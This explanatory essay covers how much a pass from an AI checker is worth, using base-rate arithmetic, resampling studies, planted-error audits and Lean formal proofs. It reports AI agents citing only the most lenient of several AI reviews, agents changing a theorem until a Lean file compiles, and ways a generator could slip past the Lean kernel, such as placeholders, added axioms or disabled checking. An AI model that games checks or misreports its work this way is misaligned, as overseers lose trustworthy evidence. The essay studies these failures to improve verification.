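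| What the auditing model saw | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| The paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did barely better than guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, but it still missed about a fifth of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged nearly a third of the sound ones. This kind of audit is an outside check only to the extent that the generator could not have written the logs itself, so the computer's record of each command is better evidence than logs the agent writes.

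ScientistOne makes such audits easier by linking each claim to its source. When it writes a sentence containing a result, it notes which line of the experiment log the number came from, and a program checks the number against that line. Of 639 numbers in its 15 papers, 627 matched to within 5%, and most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as a constant the program had mistaken for a result. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a related system whose audit sorts claims into supported, drifted and unverifiable. Keeping unverifiable claims separate is useful because a claim without a record may still be true.

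A link to a log shows that an experiment produced a number, but the experiment may not have been a good one. Meng and colleagues also submitted all 75 papers to an AI reviewer that could search the research literature. On scales from 1 to 4, the five systems averaged between 2.5 and 3.1 for clarity, but only between 1.1 and 2.3 for soundness. ScientistOne had the highest soundness score, but the reviewer accepted only six of its 15 papers. Across the systems, the reviewer's most frequent complaints were that papers lacked comparisons with published methods and relied on substitute measures without testing a complete system.

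## How much is a pass worth, and how can that be measured?

The worth of a pass depends on the task as well as the checker. A checker that misses some faults can still be useful when faults are rare. But if nearly every candidate is faulty, most of those that pass may be faulty too, even if the checker catches nine faults in ten. Measuring the worth of a pass requires verdicts from a source other than the generator or the checker.

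### The same checker on harder tasks

Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and only 1% of a generator's candidates for a hard problem are correct. Out of 1,000 candidates, 10 are correct, and 9 of those pass. The other 990 are wrong, and 99 of those pass. Only 9 of the 108 passing candidates, or about 8%, are therefore correct.

| Candidates that are right | Right ones that pass, per 1,000 | Wrong ones that pass, per 1,000 | Chance that a passed candidate is right |
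|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 630 | 30 | 95% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

In every row, a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by nine. In the last row, the odds start at 1 to 99, so a pass raises them only to 1 to 11. For a passed candidate in that row to be 95% likely to be right, the checker could accept at most about one in every 2,100 wrong candidates.

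The table can overstate how much a pass is worth, because it keeps the checker's error rates fixed. On harder tasks, wrong answers are often also harder to recognise, so the false acceptance rate tends to rise as the generator's accuracy falls.

### Trying until something passes

A common response to low accuracy is to keep generating until a candidate passes. If the attempts are independent, the first candidate to pass has the same chance of being right as any other passing candidate, which is r in the earlier formula. In the 1% example, the pipeline needs about nine attempts on average, and the candidate it accepts is right 8% of the time. That is better than 1%, but allowing more attempts will not raise it further.

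Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which solutions were correct. Each model generated at least 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The weaker the model, the more of its passing solutions failed the hidden tests. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

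These models are old, and people wrote the tests. Newer models will have a different ceiling, but a ceiling exists wherever a checker sometimes accepts wrong work. Raising it requires a better generator or a better check.

When tasks differ in difficulty, extra attempts can even make the accepted outputs worse on average. For example, suppose the same checker as before is used on 500 easy tasks, where 90% of candidates are right, and 500 hard tasks, where 1% are.

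| Procedure | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 410 | 55 | 88% |
| Attempts until something passes | 536 | 464 | 54% |

Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so most of the extra attempts go to hard tasks, where nearly everything that passes is wrong. If a wrong output does as much harm as a right one does good, a single attempt is better, with a net benefit of 355 compared with 72 when extra attempts are allowed.

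Stroebl and colleagues saw the same effect. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more common on the tasks that remained. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four Llama and Code Llama models they examined. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempt. For some models, false passes increased much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the researchers could not explain why.

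Selecting for a pass also changes which errors remain. Suppose that 95% of a generator's wrong outputs contain blatant errors and the other 5% contain subtle ones. Suppose also that the checker accepts 1% of the outputs with blatant errors and 90% of those with subtle errors. Overall, it accepts about 5% of wrong outputs. But 83% of the wrong outputs that pass contain subtle errors, so if the pipeline ran the same check on them again, it would accept about three-quarters of them. Revising an output until it passes has a similar effect, because the pipeline removes the errors the checker can detect and keeps the rest.

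In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, which he worked on with two colleagues. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in the draft. OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors and another decides whether they are real, then found one that affected three places. Liu presents OSVerify as his own group's system, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Still, the example shows that later rounds of a check can add little once earlier rounds have found nothing.

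### Expert verdicts on AI-written mathematics

Experts can measure r directly by grading outputs that have passed. They don't need to know p, α or β to do so.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report an audit of this type at Google DeepMind. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, and a public website tracks which are still open. In December 2025, the team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked as open. Aletheia, which includes a verifier that judges proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. The other 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

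| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Only four of the 13 were apparently new, and two of those each solved only part of a multi-part problem. The other nine already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these solutions there and independently rediscovered the other four. The team's experts judged that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself. The team had counted nine new results at one point, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier solutions. They warn that it could fall again.

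The worth of a pass depends on what the user wants. An answer that passed had a 31.5% chance of being a technically correct proof, a 6.5% chance of answering the intended question, and a 2% chance of being new. Most of the 50 technically correct answers that did not address the intended question arose because a term had more than one valid meaning and Aletheia had not been given the one the website used. In other cases, a condition was missing from the website's wording or from Erdős's own, which made the problem too easy. Problem 75 was copied accurately from one of his papers, but the original wording was flawed.

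These figures are approximate because most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly to narrow the answers to 27 candidates. The figures also can't be used to calculate the verifier's false acceptance rate, because nobody graded the answers it rejected. But the verifier did reduce the number of answers to examine, and the team could not have examined answers to all 700 problems.

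First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on questions from their own unpublished work. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten questions in *First Proof* (February 2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The organisers did not grade the responses. According to Liu, experts later found about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. These counts alone do not show how many wrong solutions each system put forward.

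The second batch was more formal. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems on ten new problems themselves, gave the 39 resulting solutions random animal names, and sent each to two or three expert referees. One system, which *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes, submitted solutions to nine problems and missed the tenth because of repeated technical failures. Referees found six of the nine correct apart from minor revisions, asked for major revisions to one, and rejected two. A reader who took every submission as a claim of correctness would therefore have been misled about three of the nine, although the rules asked for ten solutions, so a submission did not necessarily mean that the system considered its proof correct.

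For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a passing solution, but a mathematician with four different proofs would still need to know which one to believe. Referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out the routine parts in great detail and rushed through the hardest step, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that did not contain the claimed result, although several systems had tried to check their citations.

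A result can also be right while its proof contains errors. Liu reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after revision. Whether those 11 count as false passes depends on whether the reader needed a correct theorem or a correct proof.

### Checkers that always give the same verdict

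Research papers are harder to grade than proofs because people agree less about what a good paper must contain. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to AI models, and additional computing time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

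These reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. But they pointed to specific faults. For example, one agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could be useful.

The agents' own checks had not passed these papers. A separate instance of the model, which saw only the finished document and a review form, reviewed the drafts many times and never recommended acceptance. The agents usually responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also consulted three AI reviewing services, and the most lenient recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports.

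Reporting the most favourable of several verdicts makes a pass worth less. Suppose three checkers each independently accept 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. At least one of them will accept 99.9% of correct outputs, but also 27% of wrong ones. A pass from a single checker multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 9, while a pass from at least one of the three multiplies them by less than 4.

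Kirgis and colleagues note that they cannot determine how accurate the agents' own reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

A checker can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving bad work high scores. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), two openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, scored submissions to a machine-learning conference out of 10. Human reviewers had given an average of 6.8 to the papers they clearly accepted and 3.4 to those they clearly rejected. The models, reading only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2, so a high score from them was almost no evidence that a paper was good. Detecting either failure requires a collection of outputs that includes both good and bad ones, with each already known to be good or bad.

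### Planted errors

The easiest way to obtain bad outputs is to damage good ones. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the manuscripts. One type of error changed a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but not in the results section. Another changed a statement that accuracy improves as a network gets deeper to say that it gets worse. The two models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check claims against the results, tables and figures.

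Success varied widely with the type of error. Reading only the text, Pixtral found 67% of the invalid statistical claims, 36% of the altered numbers and none of the reversed trends. It would appear to find about a third of all errors if these three types were planted in equal numbers, but almost none if most of the planted errors were reversed trends. The overall rate is informative only if the planted errors occur in roughly the same proportions as natural ones, and nobody knows those proportions before finding the natural errors.

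Planted errors also tend to be easier to find. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in each manuscript so that a careful reader could catch the error. A researcher who had really miscalculated the speed-up would have repeated the wrong number in the abstract, the results and the table. An AI system's natural errors also seemed plausible enough for it to write them, and they may already have survived several rounds of checking. In the self-correction experiments described earlier, models that could correct planted errors rarely corrected natural ones.

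This matters for a technique that software engineers call error seeding, which estimates how many errors remain after a review. If a reviewer finds s out of S planted errors and also n natural ones, the estimated total number of natural errors is

N = n × S / s

Suppose a reviewer finds 10 of 20 planted errors and 15 natural ones. The estimated total is then 30 natural errors, of which 15 remain. This assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are only half as easy to find, the reviewer has found a quarter of them, and 45 remain.

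Planted errors work well as a minimum test. A checker that misses a planted error of some type will probably miss natural errors of that type too. Developers can also plant the same errors again after every update to see whether the checker has become worse.

A more demanding test uses errors that AI systems made in genuine attempts at a proof and that experts have already found. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds one from the second batch of First Proof, with 24 distinct errors that referees reported across 16 proofs. The selection has its own bias, because it includes only proofs on which the referees agreed and leaves out one of the four systems, whose proofs each contained many errors. The test therefore omits the errors that divide experts, which are probably among the hardest for a checker to catch.

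### Auditing a random sample

Neither kind of test shows how many errors remain in the work that a particular pipeline has accepted. To learn that, someone has to examine a random sample of it. A sound procedure would be as follows:

1. Before looking at any output, decide what counts as an error, including a correct answer to the wrong question.
2. Draw the sample at random from the outputs that passed.
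3. Mix in some outputs that failed, and remove the checker's verdicts and any sign of which system did the work.
4. Have at least two experts grade each output separately against the original request.

The third step makes the audit blind, because an expert who knows that the work has already passed may read it less carefully, and one who knows that an AI system wrote it may be unusually strict. The fourth step protects against errors in the generator's summary of the task. An expert who sees only the payroll agent's statement that it counts Monday to Friday will find that the function does so, even if the task required something else.

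Random selection is necessary because reported errors can be a small fraction of those that exist. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Liu writes that within days three were withdrawn for a sign error and 14 were revised. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because readers can report errors only in papers they have studied closely.

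The mathematics of a random audit is simple. Let e be the share of passed outputs that are wrong. If the auditors catch every error they come across, n audits will find none with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e were 3%, 100 audits would all come back clean with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, which is about 4.8%. So 100 clean audits rule out an error rate of 3% or more with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit on e after n clean audits is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

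| Random audits, all clean | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error among the 100 raises the limit to 4.7%, and two errors raise it to 6.2%. The 95% means that the method sets the limit too low in at most one audit out of 20. It is not the probability that this pipeline has an error rate below 3%, which would also depend on how good the pipeline seemed before the audit.

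The required number of audits is manageable for short programs or factual answers, but not for research. First Proof recruited 30 mathematicians to grade 39 solutions. If audits take that much expert work, most projects could manage perhaps ten, and even if all ten found no errors, up to a quarter of the accepted proofs could be wrong.

A low overall error rate can also hide a group of cases that always go wrong. If 1% of the date ranges that people enter into the payroll function include a public holiday, 100 random audits have a 37% chance of including none of them. The 3% limit would still be valid for the function as a whole, even if the function were wrong every time someone's pay depended on a holiday. Auditors who suspect such a group should draw a separate sample from it.

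### When the model or the task changes

An audit of passed outputs measures r for one generator, one checker and one mix of tasks. Also grading some of the outputs that failed the check gives separate estimates of α and β, which help predict r for a different mix.

Suppose a pipeline passes 800 of 1,000 outputs, and random samples suggest that 5% of the passes are wrong and 40% of the failures are right. Then about 760 right outputs and 40 wrong ones passed, while 80 right ones and 120 wrong ones failed. The checker accepts 760 of 840 right outputs, so β is about 90%, and 40 of 160 wrong ones, so α is 25%. About 95% of passes are right only because the generator is right 84% of the time. If the generator were right only 20% of the time on harder tasks, and α and β stayed the same, fewer than half of the passes would be right.

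Even this prediction assumes that α and β stay the same on the harder tasks, and they may not. Liu reports how well three methods of checking proofs did on three test collections, using the same fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b. Each method had to keep its rejections of valid proofs to 5% or less. The shares of invalid proofs that it then accepted were:

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
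|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict by the model | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |

On two of the collections, the single verdict could meet the limit only by accepting every proof. OSVerify did best on all three, but its false acceptance rate was almost three times as high on First Proof's research problems as on Hard2Verify. If half the proofs in each collection were valid, a proof that OSVerify passed would be about 86% likely to be valid on Hard2Verify and about 69% likely on the First Proof problems. Each collection contains between 94 and 200 proofs, so these rates are uncertain.

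A new generator can also change the rates. Stroebl and colleagues ran the same tests on every model, yet a pass was stronger evidence of correctness for some models than for others because the models made different mistakes. A developer who replaces the model behind a coding agent can't assume that last month's audit still applies, even if the new model is better on average.

Detecting a large rise in the error rate takes far fewer audits than showing that the rate is low. If an update raises the error rate among accepted outputs to 10%, 29 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Owners who audit a few outputs every week will soon notice a change of that size. Showing that the new error rate is below 1% would again take about 300 clean audits.

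### Checking the auditors

All these measurements rely on somebody's verdict, which may also be wrong. If measuring a checker requires a second checker, measuring the second requires a third, and so on. Kadaboina calls this the measurement regress in *Pramāṇa* (2026). In a small pilot with 100 programming problems, the false-positive rate of one panel of reviewer models differed by about 40 percentage points between two collections. Kadaboina suspects that much of the difference came from the quality of the reference solutions. If a reference solution is faulty, a correct verdict on it can count as a mistake. But the prompts may also have suited one collection better, and the pilot had only one human rater, so it could not separate the two explanations.

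Each level of the regress is usually easier than the one below, which keeps the regress from being fatal. Whoever plants an error needs no auditor to confirm that it is there. Somebody still has to decide whether a review has found it, but deciding whether a review mentions one particular altered number is much easier than finding every error in a research paper. In Alharbi's study, a language model, Pixtral, made these decisions, and Alharbi agreed with 92.1% of the 63 he regraded. Pixtral was also one of the two reviewers, so it might have favoured its own reviews, but agreement was similar for both reviewers, at 89.7% for Pixtral's reviews and 95.8% for Qwen's.

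The measurement also weakens as auditors miss more errors. If they recognise only 80% of errors, 100 clean audits limit the error rate to 3.7% instead of 3%. If they recognise half, the limit is 5.9%. If they share the generator's mistake and recognise none, there is no limit, however many outputs they examine. An audit by a copy of the generator risks this last case, because the chain of checks then leads back to the generator.

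Two auditors can estimate how many errors they have both missed by comparing their findings. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and recapturing animals. Suppose one auditor finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and eight are the same. The second auditor has found two-thirds of the first one's errors, so the second one's 10 errors are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would then be 15. Together they have found 14, leaving about one. This works only if the auditors miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everybody to find, as some inputs are hard for separately written programs to handle, the auditors' findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

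Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to Erdős problem 1051, which justified an important step by appeal to "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted this as common knowledge, but the fifth considered it too loose, and they still disagreed after debating it. A sixth mathematician could not have settled the question, because the five were applying different standards of proof. First Proof gave its referees a rule for such cases. A gap was minor if the referee was so confident that a specialist could repair it that the correction would not need review.

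## What can proof checkers, tests and experiments settle, and what do they leave open?

Referees can disagree about whether an appeal to a "standard" theorem leaves a gap in a proof. A proof assistant removes that disagreement, because it accepts only steps that follow from its rules. Mathematicians and AI companies now often use one called Lean.

### How Lean accepts a proof

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both expressions in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether the proof matches the theorem. One of its rules combines a proof of p and a proof of q into a proof of "p and q". Others extract a proof of p or a proof of q from a proof of "p and q".

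Suppose a theorem states that "q and p" follows from "p and q". Let h be the assumed proof of "p and q", with h.1 as its first half and h.2 as its second. The proof of the theorem is the pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩. The kernel checks that h.2 proves q and h.1 proves p, so it accepts the pair as a proof of "q and p". It would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, which proves "p and q".

People rarely write long proofs in this form by hand. They use search programs to fill in steps, or have a language model write the whole file. They don't have to trust these tools, because the kernel checks the finished proof. A formal proof is therefore a certificate in the sense used earlier. A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through, but the kernel is far smaller than the software that finds proofs, and everyone who uses Lean has a reason to want it correct.

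A generator could also try to get around the kernel. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the precautions taken when AI agents submitted Lean proofs of open conjectures. A file can contain the word "sorry", a placeholder for any missing proof. It can declare the conjecture as an axiom, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or switch off kernel checking with a debugging option.

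Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used a separate program called Comparator. It confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy, runs the whole proof through the kernel again, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in. They also have to trust the original statement, since Comparator cannot check whether it expresses what the mathematician meant.

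### A true theorem that misses the point

Students of calculus learn that if an infinite series converges, its terms tend to zero. In other words, if the running total of an endless list of numbers settles on a finite value, the numbers themselves must shrink towards zero. A model might translate this into Lean as follows:

`theorem terms_to_zero (a : ℕ → ℝ) (h : Summable a) : Tendsto a atTop (nhds 0)`

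The last part means that the terms tend to zero. "Summable" is a stricter condition than convergence, though it looks like the right one. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, a series is summable only if its total is the same regardless of the order of its terms. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to about 0.693, but other orders can give other totals, so it isn't summable. The Lean theorem is true and has a valid proof, but it doesn't cover this series. A reader who saw only the word "verified" would think that Lean had confirmed the textbook theorem rather than a weaker one.

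A statement can also be vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies its assumptions. Suppose someone proves that the payroll function is correct for every date range that lasts at least a day and ends before it starts. The same proof would work for any function, because no such range exists.

Machine-written formalisations do contain faults like these. For *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a researcher read seven that had compiled in Lean without errors. Three did not match the original mathematics. One had a "sorry" inside its central definition, another made the event and the probability measure in the theorem trivial, and the third stated only one direction of an equivalence. The other four were faithful, but the researchers had chosen their model partly because it succeeded on them.

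Sometimes the original statement is ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent's work on one part of Erdős problem 741, which uses the word "density". The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third version remains open. Lean could confirm both results but could not establish which meaning Erdős intended. Likewise, if someone had formalised Aletheia's 50 correct answers to unintended questions without noticing the misreadings, Lean would have accepted them all.

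### How often formal statements are unfaithful

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages, produced 198 translations that compiled. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded the translations, and three people reviewed the 67 that did not get high marks from both. The reviewers judged by majority that 54 of these did not express the original statement.

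At least 27% of the translations that compiled were wrong. The true share is probably slightly higher, because an expert rejected three of 70 sampled translations that both models had accepted. Most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional translations that compiled failed the test of meaning. An agent that keeps revising a file until it compiles may do so by changing the theorem.

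Newer models seem to do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of those it had produced itself without tools. An AI review attributed only four of its 54 rejections of the newer models' translations to translation errors, and most of the rest to mistakes by GPT-5.2. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it was partly judging its own work, and the review did not cover translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

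The faithfulness of a translation can also depend on whether the original proof is correct. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged its handling unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The Lean version could not compile with the error, so the system corrected the error despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A teacher who relied on the Lean check would have marked these incorrect steps as correct.

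Other projects have had fewer problems. For *M2F* (2026), a person compared every textbook theorem used as a test target with its Lean version and found nothing to correct. The researchers used model reviewers only to decide what to look at first, because such reviewers may make the same mistakes as the translator.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked argument

Even when the theorem is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative for those values. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation and produced a valid proof,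 so the Lean check confirmed the theorem without revealing the error in the written argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It released a paper and a Lean formalisation. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean result needs m + 5. For another bound, the paper and the Lean code have different inequalities and different methods of proof. The Lean code therefore does not confirm these steps.

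Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI has said its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who reuses the paper's lemma with m + 4 derivatives is relying on a result Lean has not checked.

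### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, included both formalised and unformalised results. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof by the repository's count, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that some of the results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

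Someone who doubts a formalised result has to check its statement, definitions and axioms, while someone who doubts an unformalised result has to follow the whole argument. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs without Lean verification.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error broke the argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and that the other two relied on its construction. A complete Lean proof could not contain such an error, because the kernel would reject the step that depended on it. It must also include a proof of everything it uses, whereas a written paper can cite a result whose proof is faulty.

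How much the Lean proofs help depends on the field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, considered seven relevant, and found only one formally verified.

Two months earlier, every result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had come with a Lean proof. Scientific American reports that experts still objected that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean checks whether a theorem follows from its axioms, so a passed check is no evidence that a result is new, important or fairly credited.

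### Which problems admit formal checking

A proof assistant can check an answer only if someone can state the question in its language. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each had to be expressible with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Lean versions of 50 already existed. An AI pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each translation. The process therefore relied on human judgement before any proof search began, when mistakes in the statements were still easy to fix.

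The AI systems could resolve a conjecture by proving either it or its negation. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Anyone can rely on those two proofs without knowing how often the model fails. The 66 failures are harder to interpret. A model may have found a correct argument but been unable to formalise it, perhaps because the argument relied on published results that Mathlib lacks.

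Some problems don't need a formal proof, because the answer is an object that a program can examine. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, collected 113 mostly unsolved problems of this type. For example, a program can test whether an arrangement of points has every required property. When the answer is an exact formula for a number, the program compares the formula's value with the number's known digits, usually 20 of them. Wang and colleagues regard a match as a high-confidence conjecture, not a proof.

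Their caution is justified, since e^(π√163) differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth. The two numbers would appear equal if compared after rounding to 20 digits.

Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. If a problem does ask for an object and none exists, a program that can only confirm that a given object works cannot establish this, but a Lean proof of the negation would.

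### Tests that the generator did not write

Few programs come with a formal proof, so developers mostly rely on tests. A test written by someone else can expose a misreading that the generator's own tests share. Suppose the company in the payroll example closes on 25 and 28 December 2026 and on 1 January 2027. A payroll clerk asks for the number of working days from 21 December to 1 January and expects seven, but the function returns ten. This one test, based on the company's calendar, exposes an error that the agent's own tests would miss however many it ran, because they share its misreading.

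A pass is weaker evidence than this failure because it covers only the dates tested. How far the result generalises depends on how the tester chose those dates. Tests hidden from the agent are more informative, because the agent can't write code that handles only those cases.

An outside test can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs graded by tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In another audit, it found that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, were broken.

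The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to examine, and it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI chose problems that models had failed, where such flaws were likely because a test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail. Tests with the opposite flaw, accepting wrong solutions, are more likely among the problems that models seem to solve, so searching only the failures would miss most of these tests.

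A flawed outside test can misdirect a repair just as a model's own flawed test can, so a developer should examine a surprising test failure before sending the code back for revision.

### Can a proof settle how a program behaves?

Computer scientists were debating proofs of programs long before AI systems wrote programs or proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it and use the result. They argued that proofs about programs are so long and dull that hardly anyone reads them, and that a machine printing "VERIFIED" would be no substitute for that process. They also pointed out that a program's requirements start out informal, and that no formal proof can cover the step of turning them into a formal specification.

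The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from a set of axioms or doesn't, and that mathematicians don't decide this by voting. Proof assistants have since weakened the argument about unread proofs, because nobody needs to read a long proof if many people have examined the small kernel that checks it. But the argument about informal requirements still holds, and the unfaithful Lean statements are recent evidence for it.

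The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, which is an abstract object, from a program running on a physical machine. A proof can establish properties of the algorithm, but the running program's behaviour depends on processors, electricity and other software, so people can know about it only through experience.

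Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* contained a proof that a method for searching a sorted list was correct, but the proof treated the numbers as mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. The method finds the middle of a range by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. In 2006 Joshua Bloch explained that this can fail on real computers. If the positions are 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion, their sum is too large for a standard 32-bit integer, so the computer gets a negative number and the search fails.

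Ten researchers replied to Fetzer in an angry joint letter, objecting that nobody in their field had promised certainty about physical machines. The logician Jon Barwise took a position in between. He argued that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the program and the machine, and that how well the model fits them is an empirical question.

Barwise's view fits the later evidence best. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues tested several compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, by feeding them random programs. They found errors in all of them, including CompCert, even though its developers had proved most of it correct. But CompCert's errors were outside what the proof covered. In one case, the model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The proved part had none of the errors that Yang's team found in the corresponding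 parts of the other compilers.

### Claims about the world

Claims that no proof can settle need outside evidence from sources, records or observations. Each of these establishes something narrower than the claim.

A library database shows whether a cited paper exists, and a text search shows whether the quoted words appear in it. Somebody then has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Even if it does, looking up the paper cannot settle whether the paper is right.

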